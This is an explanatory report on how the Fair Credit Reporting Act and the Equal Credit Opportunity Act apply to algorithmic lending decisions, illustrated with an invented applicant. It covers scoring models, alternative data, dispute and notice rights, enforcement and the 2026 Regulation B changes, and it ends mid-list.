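# Can the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protect US borrowers from algorithmic lending decisions?

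## What happens to a loan application when an algorithm decides it, and which laws apply?

Two federal statutes from the 1970s set most of the rules for how US lenders may judge applicants for consumer credit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 regulates the companies that keep files on consumers and sell those files to lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which Congress widened in 1976, forbids lenders to discriminate and entitles applicants to the reasons for a refusal. Congress wrote both laws for a market in which loan officers worked from paper files and the more advanced lenders added up points on a printed card.

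Software now makes many lending decisions. Upstart, whose models are used by more than 100 banks and credit unions, says over 90% of its loans go through without any human intervention on its side. Lenders can now also use non-traditional data, meaning information outside the core files of the national credit bureaus. The Congressional Research Service's *Alternative Data in Financial Services* (2024) lists examples including rent payments, checking-account transactions, education, browsing habits and social media.

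### One application, four sources of data

Denise Walker, an invented applicant, is 26, works two jobs and wants a $5,000 personal loan to repair her car and pay off a credit card. She applies on an online lender's website, and the lender's software refuses her in less than a minute, before anyone there has looked at her application. The software used four sets of information, and each reached it by a different route.

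It bought her credit file from one of the three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The file lists only one credit card and one late payment, which the card issuer had reported to the bureau. The FCRA calls the issuer a furnisher, the file a consumer report, and the bureau a consumer reporting agency, which is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply reports to others.

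During the application, Denise also picked her bank from a menu and logged in. That let a data aggregator, a company that fetches account data with the customer's permission, copy a year of her transactions and pass them to the lender. The lender's software used them to calculate a few figures, such as her average balance, how regularly she was paid and how many times she overdrew her account.

Meanwhile, the lender's own website recorded the make of her phone, her email provider, the time of her visit, her typing errors and the link she arrived by, so none of this data came from an outside company. Munsterman (2025) lists signals of this kind in *When Algorithms Judge Your Credit*.

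Finally, the lender sent Denise's name, email address and phone number to a data company and bought a single score, which the company calculates from social media profiles and the accounts connected to them. Denise has never dealt with this company and does not know it exists.

### From data to a decision

The lender built its model from old loans. For each one it had the information available on the day of the application, and it knew whether the borrower later repaid or defaulted. The traditional technique, logistic regression, gives every input a weight, and a computer searches for the weights that make the predicted chances of default fit the recorded outcomes best. For a new applicant the model multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to a starting value. The total, z, is the natural logarithm of the odds of default, and a standard formula turns it into a probability:

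p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose an applicant who is average in every respect has a z of −3.0, which means a 4.7% chance of default. Denise's four inputs move her z away from that average as follows (all figures are invented).

| Input | Supplier | Change in z | Scorecard points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau file | National credit bureau | +0.5 | −14 |
| Bank transactions | Her bank, through a data aggregator | −0.3 | +9 |
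| Device and browsing data | The lender's own website | +0.4 | −12 |
| Social-media-based score | Data company | +0.6 | −17 |

Her total is −1.8, which corresponds to an estimated 14.2% chance of default. The lender's cut-off is 12%, so the software refuses her. Her estimate would have been 8.3% with an average social media score, 9.1% with an average bureau file, or 10.0% with average device data. Any one of these changes would have got her the loan, so even in a model this simple there is no single reason for the refusal, although her social media score contributed most.

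The lender uses the same estimate to set the interest rate for applicants it approves. If it expects to lose 60% of the money on a loan that goes bad, a 14.2% risk of default means an average loss of about $425 for each $5,000 it lends. Denise's risk would be 5.7% based on her bureau file and bank data alone, and the expected loss would be about $170. The lender adds this loss to its other costs and picks an interest rate to cover them. Above some level of risk it won't lend at any rate, perhaps because state law caps interest or because the higher payments would push more borrowers into default. People at the lender decide where to put this cut-off. Because Denise never gets the loan, the lender never finds out whether she would have repaid it, so it can't use her case to correct the model.

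A points scorecard does the same arithmetic in a more readable form. The lender multiplies each weight by a constant and rounds the result. On a scale where the average applicant has 600 points and every 20 extra points halve the odds of default, Denise gets 566 and the cut-off is 571. Anyone with the scorecard can see where she lost points. Congress had systems like this in mind in 1976. The U.S. Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2021) lets a creditor use an "empirically derived credit system" that considers age if the system is statistically sound and never counts an elderly applicant's age against her. An examiner can check the second condition by reading the scorecard's row for age.

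Machine-learning models don't assign a fixed number of points to each input. XGBoost, one of the most popular techniques in lending, builds a long series of small decision trees. Each tree is a handful of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has had more than two overdrafts or has a credit file less than three years old. The software fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, then adds up the results. The output is still a chance of default, and the lender uses it in the same way. But the effect of each input now depends on the others. Applying at one in the morning might have no effect if the applicant has a long credit file, but a large effect if the file is short. The points for each input would therefore differ between applicants, and to find Denise's, the lender would need a second calculation, called a feature attribution, which divides her score among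 the inputs.

This complexity improves predictions modestly. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), by the nonprofit research center FinRegLab, compared logistic regression with XGBoost on the same bureau and bank-account data and found that machine learning improved predictive accuracy by up to 2%. FinRegLab checked the predictions against repayment on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. The most accurate model combined machine learning with both kinds of data, and it also approved the most applicants at most of the risk cut-offs tested. On a large loan book, an improvement of this size could considerably benefit the lender and the extra people it approves.

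### What each law does

The FCRA requires consumer reporting agencies to adopt reasonable procedures for the accuracy, relevance, confidentiality and proper use of the information they sell (U.S. Code, *Congressional findings and statement of purpose*). A lender that refuses someone because of a consumer report must name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors.

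ECOA prohibits creditors from discriminating against applicants because of their race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, because they receive public assistance, or because they have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. A creditor is, broadly, anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions. Creditors must also notify applicants of their decision within 30 days of a completed application, and applicants who are refused are entitled to the specific reasons.

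For Denise, the two acts differ mostly in whether the source of the data matters. ECOA's duties fall on the lender, so they cover all four inputs, while the FCRA's duties depend on who supplied the data. She has the full set of FCRA rights for the bureau file. If information came from an outside company that is not a consumer reporting agency, the U.S. Code lets her write to the lender within 60 days, and the lender must then disclose the "nature of the information". That provision gives her no copy and no right to dispute anything. The same part of the act has no equivalent for what the lender recorded on its own website. Denise can therefore see and challenge the social media score if the company that sold it is a consumer reporting agency. Otherwise, she may learn only that her online presence played some part.

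### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that Congress created in 2010, writes most of the regulations under both acts. Its ECOA regulation is called Regulation B.

Enforcement is more scattered. Under the U.S. Code, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency enforces ECOA against national banks, the Federal Reserve against state banks that belong to its system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation against other insured banks. Federal credit unions have their own regulator. The CFPB can enforce the act across these categories, within the limits of its founding statute, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers everyone the act does not assign to another agency. The U.S. Code's *Administrative enforcement* section divides FCRA enforcement in much the same way. Denise's lender is not a bank, so the CFPB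 and the FTC are the federal agencies that matter for her loan, and they are also the ones that matter for the data company.

The FCRA also lets a state's chief law officer sue on behalf of residents and recover up to $1,000 for each willful or negligent violation. ECOA leaves state laws against credit discrimination in force unless they conflict with it. The U.S. Code's *Applicability of other laws* bars the CFPB from declaring a state law inconsistent with ECOA if that law gives applicants greater protection.

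Denise can also sue herself. For a willful violation of the FCRA, the U.S. Code's *Civil liability for willful noncompliance* gives her either her actual losses or between $100 and $1,000, plus any punitive damages the court allows. For a negligent violation, she recovers only her actual losses. ECOA provides for actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In an ECOA class action, total punitive damages cannot exceed the lesser of $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth. Under both acts, a losing defendant also pays her lawyer's reasonable fees, which probably matters more than the damages in a dispute over a $5,000 loan.

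### Statute, regulation, comment, guidance

These bodies rely on four kinds of legal text, which differ greatly in legal force. A statute binds everyone, including regulators and courts, and only Congress can change it. A regulation also binds lenders, but the agency that wrote it can change it after publishing a proposal and considering public comments, and a court can strike it down if it conflicts with the statute. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading.

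An official comment is the CFPB's published interpretation of a passage in its regulation. It does not bind a court, but ECOA gives lenders a strong reason to follow it. According to the U.S. Code, a creditor that follows an official regulation or interpretation in good faith is not liable under the act, even if a court later finds the text invalid.

Guidance is anything less formal, such as bulletins and policy statements. It shows how an agency reads the law and what it may pursue, but it creates no new duties. In the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), for instance, several agencies, including the CFPB and FTC, said that existing legal powers apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". An agency can withdraw guidance quickly. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the CFPB withdrew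 a 2020 advisory on credit programs for underserved communities, calling it "now outdated".

The ranking matters now because the CFPB has just rewritten Regulation B. It published the new version on April 22, 2026, with effect from July 21. Among other changes, the regulation no longer recognizes disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a neutral rule that lacks sufficient business justification or has a less harmful substitute (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The text of ECOA has not changed, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) considered it unclear whether courts would accept the CFPB's reading. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations asked a federal court to decide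 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second such suit. Even if the challengers win, a lender that relied on the new regulation in the meantime can invoke the good-faith clause.

### What a safeguard would have to give Denise

Almost any rule about lending could pass for a safeguard, so it helps to be specific about what Denise would need.

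She would need to know the lender's sources as well as its reasons. If the lender gave "limited credit experience" as the reason in its letter, that might be accurate about her bureau file, but she still wouldn't know about the social media score, which took more points off her total than anything else.

Suppose the data company confused Denise Walker with someone of the same name and gave her the wrong score. Replacing it with an average score would bring her estimated risk under the cut-off. To get the score corrected, she would have to see it, prove that it is wrong and make sure that the correction reaches the lender.

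Being able to contest the decision is a separate matter, because a decision can be poor even when every input is accurate. The model may treat a late-night application as a warning sign, when Denise applied late because she works evenings. She would need someone with the authority to change the outcome, and the lender would need a duty to consider her explanation.

She would also need protection from a lender that judges her by her race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. None of the four inputs is a protected characteristic, but any of them could be a proxy, a variable that stands in for one because the two are correlated. For example, the accounts connected to hers might track ethnicity, and her choice of email provider might track age. Denise can't detect this from her own refusal or from a letter about it, because someone would have to compare results across thousands of applicants,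 using data that the lender holds.

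## How was the Fair Credit Reporting Act designed to protect borrowers?

Consumer credit in the United States grew from $55 billion in 1946 to $556 billion in 1970, after adjusting for inflation, according to Beales's (2003) Senate testimony for the FTC. Banks and department stores that lent on this scale couldn't know their customers personally, so they bought information about them from credit bureaus.

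The bureaus' files held more than payment records. A July 1971 newspaper report, Papers Past's *U.S. moves to curb prying*, distinguished "hard data" from "soft data". Hard data covered a person's career, income and history of paying bills. Most errors in it were clerical and easy to fix once noticed. Soft data was closer to gossip, and errors in it were much harder to correct. Investigators collected some of it by asking neighbors and acquaintances about a person's character and way of life. People rarely had a chance to notice either kind of error because the bureaus did not let them see their files.

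Someone who did find out about a false report could sue the credit bureau for defamation, but most courts gave bureaus a conditional privilege, so the claim usually failed unless the bureau had acted with malice or something close to it.

In 1969 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on a bill to help consumers protect themselves against "arbitrary, erroneous, and malicious credit information" (Senate Committee on Banking and Currency, *Fair credit reporting*, 1969). EBSCO's *Congress Passes the Fair Credit Reporting Act* names Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin as a key figure. The House had its own bill. According to Cardon's March 1970 memo to the Federal Reserve's governors, *Request for Board's report on Fair Credit Reporting Act*, it aimed to keep credit information accurate, current and relevant, let people correct errors, and limit access to legitimate users. Congress passed the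 act in October 1970, and it took effect in April 1971.

### A law about files

The aims in Cardon's memo all concern the credit report, not what a lender does after reading it. The finished act (15 U.S.C. § 1681 et seq.) has the same focus. In its findings, Congress first says that the banking system depends on fair and accurate credit reporting, then turns to the "grave responsibilities" of the agencies that do the reporting.

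Most of the duties therefore fall on the consumer reporting agency, the company that sells the report. The act regulates the lender mainly as the agency's customer. The lender needs a proper reason to buy a report and must tell an applicant when a report counted against her, but it is otherwise largely free to interpret the report as it likes. In 1971, the FCRA allowed a lender to refuse every applicant with even a single late payment, and it still does.

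This was a sensible response to the abuses of the time. Secrecy and bad information were problems with how the bureaus handled their files, so Congress could address them without deciding who deserved a loan. Congress also wanted lenders to keep using credit reports, and the act's statement of purpose refers to "meeting the needs of commerce".

*Reputation under Regulation*, a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the act gives consumers little or no privacy or control, and that the credit reporting industry benefited when Congress displaced common-law claims. The argument has some merit, because section 1681h(e) bars most defamation, privacy and negligence claims based on what a consumer learned through the act's disclosures, unless someone supplied false information with malice or willful intent to injure. But those claims were already weak before 1970. Consumers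 probably came out ahead, because they gave up lawsuits they would mostly have lost in exchange for access to their files.

### Who may buy a report

The first protection limits who can see a borrower's file. Section 1681b of the U.S. Code, *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, allows an agency to supply a report in the circumstances it lists "and no other". These include credit, employment, insurance underwriting, some government licenses and benefits, court orders and the consumer's written instructions. The list also has a catch-all for a "legitimate business need".

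Credit is one of the easier purposes to satisfy. An employer needs a job applicant's written authorization to obtain a report, but a lender only has to intend to use the information for a credit transaction involving the consumer, so Denise's application was enough.

To keep out buyers without a permissible purpose, the U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures*, section 1681e, requires agencies to have prospective buyers identify themselves and certify why they want a report. Agencies must make a reasonable effort to verify both for new customers. In 1996, Congress prohibited anyone from obtaining or using a report without a permissible purpose, which put a duty on buyers as well as sellers. It also narrowed the catch-all purpose, which had covered any business transaction "involving the consumer", to transactions the consumer started and reviews of accounts she already has.

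According to an FTC summary of Beales's testimony, these limits have promoted privacy since 1970. They stop an employer or landlord from looking up an acquaintance out of curiosity. But they don't let Denise opt out of having a file, and every lender she applies to is allowed to see it. A bureau can also sell a lender a list of people who meet the lender's criteria for a firm offer of credit, even if they haven't applied. Denise can take her name off such lists for five years by notifying the bureau, or for longer by signing a form.

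The Act's list of permitted purposes does not include ordinary advertising, so a company that sold consumer reports to lenders could not also sell them to advertisers. This restriction could be expensive for a company that trades in personal data more widely.

### How accurate a report has to be

Under section 1681e(b), an agency preparing a report must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the individual. An agency can report something false without breaking this rule if its procedures were reasonable. A court therefore has to examine the agency's procedures as well as whether it made a mistake.

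A bureau might put another Denise Walker's unpaid loan in Denise's file. The loan may be real and the amount correct, but the information is wrong about her. A bureau could prevent many such mix-ups by requiring an exact match of name, Social Security number and address, but it would then fail to recognize some people who had recently moved, married or made a typing error on a form.

Congress considered this trade-off in 2003. It told the FTC to study whether exact matching would improve accuracy, and what happened when bureaus accepted partial matches of Social Security numbers. It also ordered a long-running study of errors in consumer reports, with interim findings every two years. Congress did not change the wording of the accuracy duty, so what counts as a reasonable procedure still depends on the circumstances.

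### Opening the file

The U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers* (section 1681g) gives people the right to see their files. On request, a consumer reporting agency must disclose all the information in a person's file, where it came from, and who has obtained a report on them in the past year, or the past two years for reports to employers.

Congress still allowed gossip in investigative consumer reports, which draw on interviews with people who know the consumer. The consumer can read what these people said, but the agency can withhold their names unless she sues. Under section 1681l, an agency may not repeat damaging material from one investigative report in a later report unless it has verified the material again or received it within the previous three months. Public records are exempt from this rule.

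In 2003 Congress also gave everyone the right to a free yearly credit report from each nationwide bureau. When the website for requesting these reports opened to residents of western states in December 2004, the bureaus blocked links to it from other sites. They cited security concerns, which *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) and the Privacy of Your Credit*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, called "bogus".

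The right to see everything has one large exception, because an agency does not have to include "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors" when it discloses a file. Denise could therefore read every entry about her credit card without learning the score the bureau had calculated from them.

The 2003 amendments partly filled this gap with a separate right to request a score, in section 1681g(f). For a reasonable fee, the consumer gets:

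- her score and the range of possible scores
- up to four key factors that lowered it, in order of importance
- the date of the score
- the name of whoever supplied the score or the file behind it

If the number of recent inquiries about a consumer was a key factor in her score, the agency must list that too, even if that makes five factors. For Denise, the factors might be a short credit history and a late payment. The agency must also warn her that the lender may use a different score. Lenders can choose among many scoring models or build their own, so a consumer who checks her score before applying may see one that no lender will use.

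### Disputing what it contains

Section 1681i of the U.S. Code, *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, also lets a consumer dispute the accuracy or completeness of any item in her file for free. The credit reporting agency has five business days to pass the dispute to whoever supplied the item, and normally 30 days to finish a reasonable reinvestigation. It can take up to 15 more days if the consumer sends relevant information during that period. Before 1996, the law required the agency only to act "within a reasonable period of time".

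If a disputed item is found to be inaccurate or incomplete, or can't be verified, the agency must correct or delete it. A consumer therefore does not have to prove that a debt never existed if the company reporting it can't verify it. If the agency keeps the item, she can add a statement to her file, which the agency may limit to 100 words if it helps her write a clear one.

The borrower can also ask the agency to notify anyone who received the wrong information in the previous six months for a credit decision. Section 1681i does not require a lender to reconsider the application it refused.

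### Duties for the companies that supply the data

Credit bureaus mostly report information that others give them. In 1970 Congress made the bureaus almost entirely responsible for the accuracy of that information, although banks and stores created most of the records and were better able to check them.

Congress changed this in 1996 by adding section 1681s-2, which covers furnishers. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of furnishers of information to consumer reporting agencies* (2018) bars a furnisher from reporting information that it "knows or has reasonable cause to believe" is inaccurate. A furnisher must also investigate when a bureau passes on a dispute. If Denise says a payment reported as late was on time, the bureau will ask the card issuer, which has to check its records.

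These duties apply only to what a company chooses to report. The FCRA does not make a landlord report that Denise has paid her rent on time for five years, so her credit report can be accurate and still leave out most of the evidence in her favor. Congress recognized this problem in 2003, when it asked the FTC to identify common transactions that would help to show creditworthiness but that companies did not generally report, and to suggest ways to encourage voluntary reporting.

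### What the lender has to tell her

All of these rights depend on a person knowing that a file exists and that it affected a decision about her. She learns this from the notice required by section 1681m(a). A lender must give the notice whenever it takes adverse action "based in whole or in part" on a consumer report, even if the report played only a minor role.

The notice must name the agency, give its address and telephone number, and tell the consumer about the right to dispute errors and the right to a free copy of the report, including the 60-day deadline for getting it. The notice must also state that the agency did not make the decision and can't explain it. Denise can therefore go to the agency about the facts in her report, but she has to rely on ECOA to get the reasons from the lender.

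The free credit report that a refused applicant can request may differ from the one the lender saw, because it reflects her file on the day she asks, and the file may have changed since the refusal. In 2003 Congress asked the FTC to study the effects of giving refused applicants the same report the creditor had used. Since 1996, credit reporting agencies have not been allowed to stop a lender from showing a refused applicant the report, but the lender doesn't have to show it.

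The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a requirement that lenders who use a credit score in their decision disclose it in the notice, along with the range of possible scores, the key factors behind the score, its date and its source. This improves on the older right to request a score from a bureau, because the consumer learns the score the lender used.

It may not help Denise much. The act's definition of a credit score excludes "any other elements of the underwriting process or underwriting decision", so her lender could argue that the 14.2% estimate from its own model is part of its underwriting, and not a credit score that it has to disclose. Even when a lender discloses a score, the key factors explain only that score, and might not be the reasons for the refusal if the lender also considered other things.

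Borrowers who get a loan on worse terms have a similar right. Section 1681m(h), also added in 2003, requires a notice when a lender uses a consumer report and offers terms materially less favorable than those a substantial proportion of its customers can get. If Denise's lender had approved her at a much higher rate than most borrowers because of her bureau file, it would have had to tell her the agency's name, how to get a free report and any credit score it used. The lender would not have had to send this notice if she had asked for specific terms and got them.

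Under the U.S. Code, a lender is not liable for violating section 1681m if it can show that it had reasonable procedures for complying with that section.

### What the design takes for granted

These protections work reasonably well for the late payment on Denise's credit card. The notice names the bureau, so she can get her file and check whether the entry is right. They work less well for the rest of her application because the act was designed for certain kinds of reporting agency and information.

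The borrower has to know who keeps her file before she can ask for it. The three national bureaus are easy to look up, and the free yearly reports come from nationwide companies like them. But she had never heard of the social media scoring company before she applied, so she had no reason to contact it. If the company is a consumer reporting agency, the lender has to name it in a notice, which she receives only after losing the loan. She can then ask the company for her file and its sources.

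The dispute procedure also works best on statements that are true or false. A card issuer's records can show whether a payment arrived on March 3. The procedure works well too if the scoring company has confused her with another Denise Walker, because that is a factual error. But suppose the profiles are hers, and the company gives her a low score because people with similar accounts have tended to default. That prediction may be correct on average. The company can confirm every fact about her profiles without changing the score, and it is hard to see what "inaccurate" would mean for a prediction about a loan she never received.

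The act also exempts agencies that only distribute another firm's credit score from handling disputes about it under these provisions. They can send the consumer to the developer instead. The exemption doesn't cover an agency that develops or modifies the score, so the scoring company in Denise's case could not use it.

Finally, the act was designed for files that exist before the application. Denise could have checked her bureau file a month earlier and fixed any mistakes, but the lender recorded her typing errors and the time of her visit while she was filling in the form, so she couldn't have checked those in advance. The social media score may not have existed either until the lender ordered it, and section 1681g(f) does not require an agency to keep credit scores in its files afterwards. If she requested her file, she might find the underlying profiles but not the score that lost her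 17 points.

### What the act leaves to lenders

Relevance was one of the aims in Cardon's memo, and the word "relevancy" is still in the act's statement of purpose. But the act's operative sections contain no general test for relevance, so an agency does not have to show that an item in a report has anything to do with repaying a loan.

The act restricts a few specific kinds of information. Section 1681c stops agencies from reporting bankruptcies more than ten years old and, for most loans, most other negative information after seven years. In 2003 Congress went further with medical information. Section 1681b(g) forbids creditors to obtain or use it in deciding who is eligible for credit, with exceptions for coded information about medical debts and for uses that regulations permit. This provision restricts the lender's own judgment, so Congress was evidently willing to put some kinds of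 data off limits.

It has not done the same for a phone's make, an email provider or a social media profile. The act also doesn't limit how much weight a lender gives to any permitted input. A lender may let one late payment outweigh ten years of regular ones, and the FCRA doesn't require it to test or justify that weight.

In 2003, Congress ordered the FTC and the Federal Reserve to study which factors scoring models used and how they affected people of different races, ages and incomes. The study also had to consider whether lenders could get comparable results from factors that did less harm to protected groups. The agencies had two years to report, and lenders could still choose their own inputs in the meantime.

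## How was the Equal Credit Opportunity Act designed to protect borrowers?

The FCRA lets lenders decide how much weight to give an accurate report. In the early 1970s, some lenders gave a lot of weight to whether the applicant was a woman. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) cites congressional testimony that some lenders would not give a single woman a mortgage unless a man co-signed it.

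Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in October 1974. The original act covered only sex and marital status. It was meant to make credit "equally available to all creditworthy customers" regardless of either, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Scope of prohibition*. The act took effect a year later, along with the Federal Reserve Board's first version of Regulation B.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Annual Report to Congress on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1977) describes that first regulation, and its details suggest how lenders had treated women. A lender could no longer refuse a creditworthy woman her own account because she was married, discount her income because of her sex, ask whether she planned to have children, or use statistics on how likely women were to leave work to raise a family.

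The ban on statistics goes well beyond anything in the FCRA. The Board prohibited lenders from using the figures, even if they were accurate and might have improved predictions, because a woman who intended to keep working would have been penalized for what other women did.

From June 1977, the regulation also required lenders that reported to credit bureaus to report a couple's shared accounts for both spouses, so that married women would build their own credit histories.

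### Who else the act protects

In 1973, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation recommended that the ban also cover race, color, religion and national origin, according to its letter in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *1976/03/19 HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976). Congress added all four in 1976, along with age (for anyone old enough to sign a contract), income from public assistance, and the good-faith exercise of rights under the Consumer Credit Protection Act.

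In a letter in the same file, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights told the White House that there was adequate evidence of lenders refusing creditworthy people on these grounds. Foreign policy also played a part. President Ford had endorsed the change in November 1975 as part of his response to the Arab boycott, which had raised fears of religious discrimination by American firms. ECOA was useful for this purpose because it applies to business loans as well as consumer loans. Ford signed the amendments in March 1976, and the new protected characteristics took effect a year later.

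The last item on the list covers rights under the FCRA, which is part of the Consumer Credit Protection Act, so a lender may not refuse Denise because she disputed an entry in her bureau file. A model that took points off for a recent dispute would probably break this rule.

### Why lenders have to give reasons

The 1976 amendments also created the duty to explain a refusal. This duty was in the Senate bill but not the House bill. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation*, Judge Politz (1983) quotes the Senate committee's explanation.

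The committee called the duty to give reasons "a strong and necessary adjunct" to the ban on discrimination, because lenders would discriminate less if they knew they had to explain themselves. A loan officer who rejected a woman because of her sex would have to give some other reason in writing, which she or a regulator could check against her file. This deters discrimination if someone knows the real reason and wants to hide it, but there may be nobody like that at Denise's lender. If its model took points off for an email provider popular with older people, the lender could state that reason honestly without noticing whom it affected.

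The committee also expected the reasons to have a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit". Its examples of reasons were a short residence in the area, a recent change of job and too much existing debt. Applicants could understand all of these, and could often fix them or wait until they no longer applied.

Finally, a stated reason would give people a chance to correct mistakes. In a March 1976 memo to the White House, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the government's Office of Consumer Affairs argued that the right to learn what is in a credit file means more to someone who knows why the lender refused her. The office also expected the extra cost to be negligible, since nearly all the same lenders already had to send FCRA notices.

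Terry Fischl needed both laws after General Motors Acceptance Corporation rejected his 1980 application for $12,000 to buy a BMW. The lender's form letter said "credit references are insufficient" and indicated that no outside information was involved. In fact, the lender had bought a credit report, which listed one of his two current jobs as a past one and recorded a Sears account in good standing as only an inquiry. The lender's actual concerns were his short credit history and the lack of any record of him keeping up payments as large as the car loan required.

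The appeals court held that the lender had violated both acts. Fischl couldn't tell from the letter what he needed to improve, and the lender had not given him the bureau's name so that he could check his report for errors. The trial judge had thought the FCRA notice unnecessary because the report contained nothing bad about him. Politz disagreed, since the lender had relied on the report in deciding that his record was too thin. Many applicants with short files, including Denise, could be in the same position.

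A year later, in *Jochum v. Pico Credit Corporation of Westbank*, Judge Tate (1984) of the same court held that a married couple could sue a lender for failing to give them written reasons, even though they had not alleged discrimination. This makes the duty to give reasons much easier to enforce than the ban on discrimination, because the applicant only has to show what the lender did or didn't send her.

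### Every creditor, whatever the data

ECOA applies to creditors, which the statute defines broadly. The definition, reproduced in the Justice Department's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, covers anyone who regularly extends, renews or continues credit, or who regularly arranges for someone else to do so. It also covers a company that takes over a loan from the original creditor, if that company participates in the decision to lend.

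Suppose Denise had applied through a website that finds borrowers for a bank, and the bank then sold its loans to an investment fund. The bank is a creditor because it lends the money, and the website is one because it regularly arranges the loans. The fund is a creditor only if it helps decide who gets the loans. A company that sells the lender a score but takes no part in granting or arranging credit is not a creditor.

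This definition does not depend on where the lender gets its information. If the lender refused Denise because of browsing history bought from a company the FCRA doesn't cover, it would still have to give her its reasons, and it could not use the history to discriminate. The ban on discrimination applies to "any aspect of a credit transaction", so it also covers the interest rate, the credit limit and how the lender treats her after she gets the loan.

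But the act does very little to keep such data out of the decision. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a creditor "may consider any information obtained" as long as it does not use it to discriminate on a prohibited basis. The lender can therefore consider Denise's typing errors or her choice of phone without first showing that they are related to repayment.

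### Scoring systems and age

Some lenders were already scoring applications by formula in 1976, and Congress had to decide whether a formula could include age. The House bill would have let lenders favor certain age groups. The Senate bill would have let a scientifically sound scoring system use both age and public assistance income. The compromise allowed age but not public assistance, and protected elderly applicants from losing points for their age. The conference committee said it did not expect the Federal Reserve Board to approve each scoring system.

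Instead, the Board wrote a general standard into Regulation B. To count as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", a scoring system has to meet four conditions:

- Its data come from comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable recent period.
- Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests.
- The developer used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
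- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when its predictions get worse.

The regulation sets no timetable for revalidation. The CFPB suggests checking the delinquency rate in each score band, or whether recent applicants still resemble those in the validation data. A lender may use a system that someone else built from several lenders' records, but it must validate the system on its own customers once it has the data.

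A system that meets the standard may use age to predict default. Regulation B defines "elderly" as 62 or over, because 62 was the earliest age at which Social Security paid retirement benefits. An elderly applicant must get at least as many points for age as any younger group. If a scorecard gives 10 points to people under 30, 25 to those from 30 to 49, and 35 to those from 50 to 61, everyone aged 62 or over must get at least 35, even if the lender's records show that they default more often.

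Denise is 26, so this scorecard would legally give her 10 points. The ban on age discrimination is much weaker for younger adults than it sounds.

The rule for elderly applicants is harder to check in a model made of decision trees, which has no single row for age. The lender would have to rescore each elderly applicant at a range of younger ages to be sure her real age never counted against her.

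Lenders that evaluate applicants without a qualifying system can consider age only as evidence of something else that matters to repayment. A loan officer might ask, for example, whether a 64-year-old's income will fall when she retires.

The CFPB explains that the four conditions determine whether a credit scoring system may use age as a predictive factor. They are not a general test of a model's quality. Denise's lender left age out of its model, so Regulation B does not require the model to meet them, and the lender could use a badly validated social media score without breaking this part of the rules. No scoring system may use race, sex or any other protected characteristic apart from age as a variable, however well it predicts.

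### The ban on asking about race and sex

Regulation B also tries to prevent discrimination by limiting what lenders know about applicants. With certain exceptions, a creditor may not ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex.

Mortgages are the main exception. In late 1976 the Federal Reserve Board proposed that mortgage lenders record each applicant's race or national origin, sex, marital status and age, so that regulators could look for discrimination. The proposal drew more than 500 comments, many of them critical. The Board adopted the requirement for home-purchase loans but let applicants decline to answer. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 also requires many mortgage lenders to collect and report data on race and sex.

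Lenders can also ask for some of this information when they run special programs for disadvantaged groups or collect data on small-business lending under a 2010 amendment to ECOA. In 2003 the Federal Reserve added an exception for self-tests, in which a lender collects the information specifically to check its own compliance. The lender has to tell applicants that answering is voluntary. Kumar and colleagues report that these self-tests are very uncommon, possibly because lenders worry that the results would help people sue them.

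In 2003, the Federal Reserve considered going further and dropping the general ban. It kept the ban partly because lenders might use the information to discriminate. It also thought the results would not be comparable, because some lenders would collect nothing and others would use inconsistent methods. A uniform collection requirement would largely solve this second problem, which arises when collection is voluntary. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2008 that mandatory collection could help researchers and regulators, though it might be costly for lenders.

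The ban made more sense when people made the decisions. A loan officer working from a paper form might not know an applicant's race, which would make it harder to discriminate. A model can pick up much the same information from proxies, but Denise's lender has no record of her race and can't directly compare its results for different racial groups. In some enforcement cases, the CFPB has had to estimate borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses.

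### What the 2026 rule left alone

Besides dropping disparate impact, the CFPB's rewrite of Regulation B narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and tightened the conditions for special credit programs run by for-profit lenders. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, strongly opposes these changes, but NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* also lists parts of the regulation that survived:

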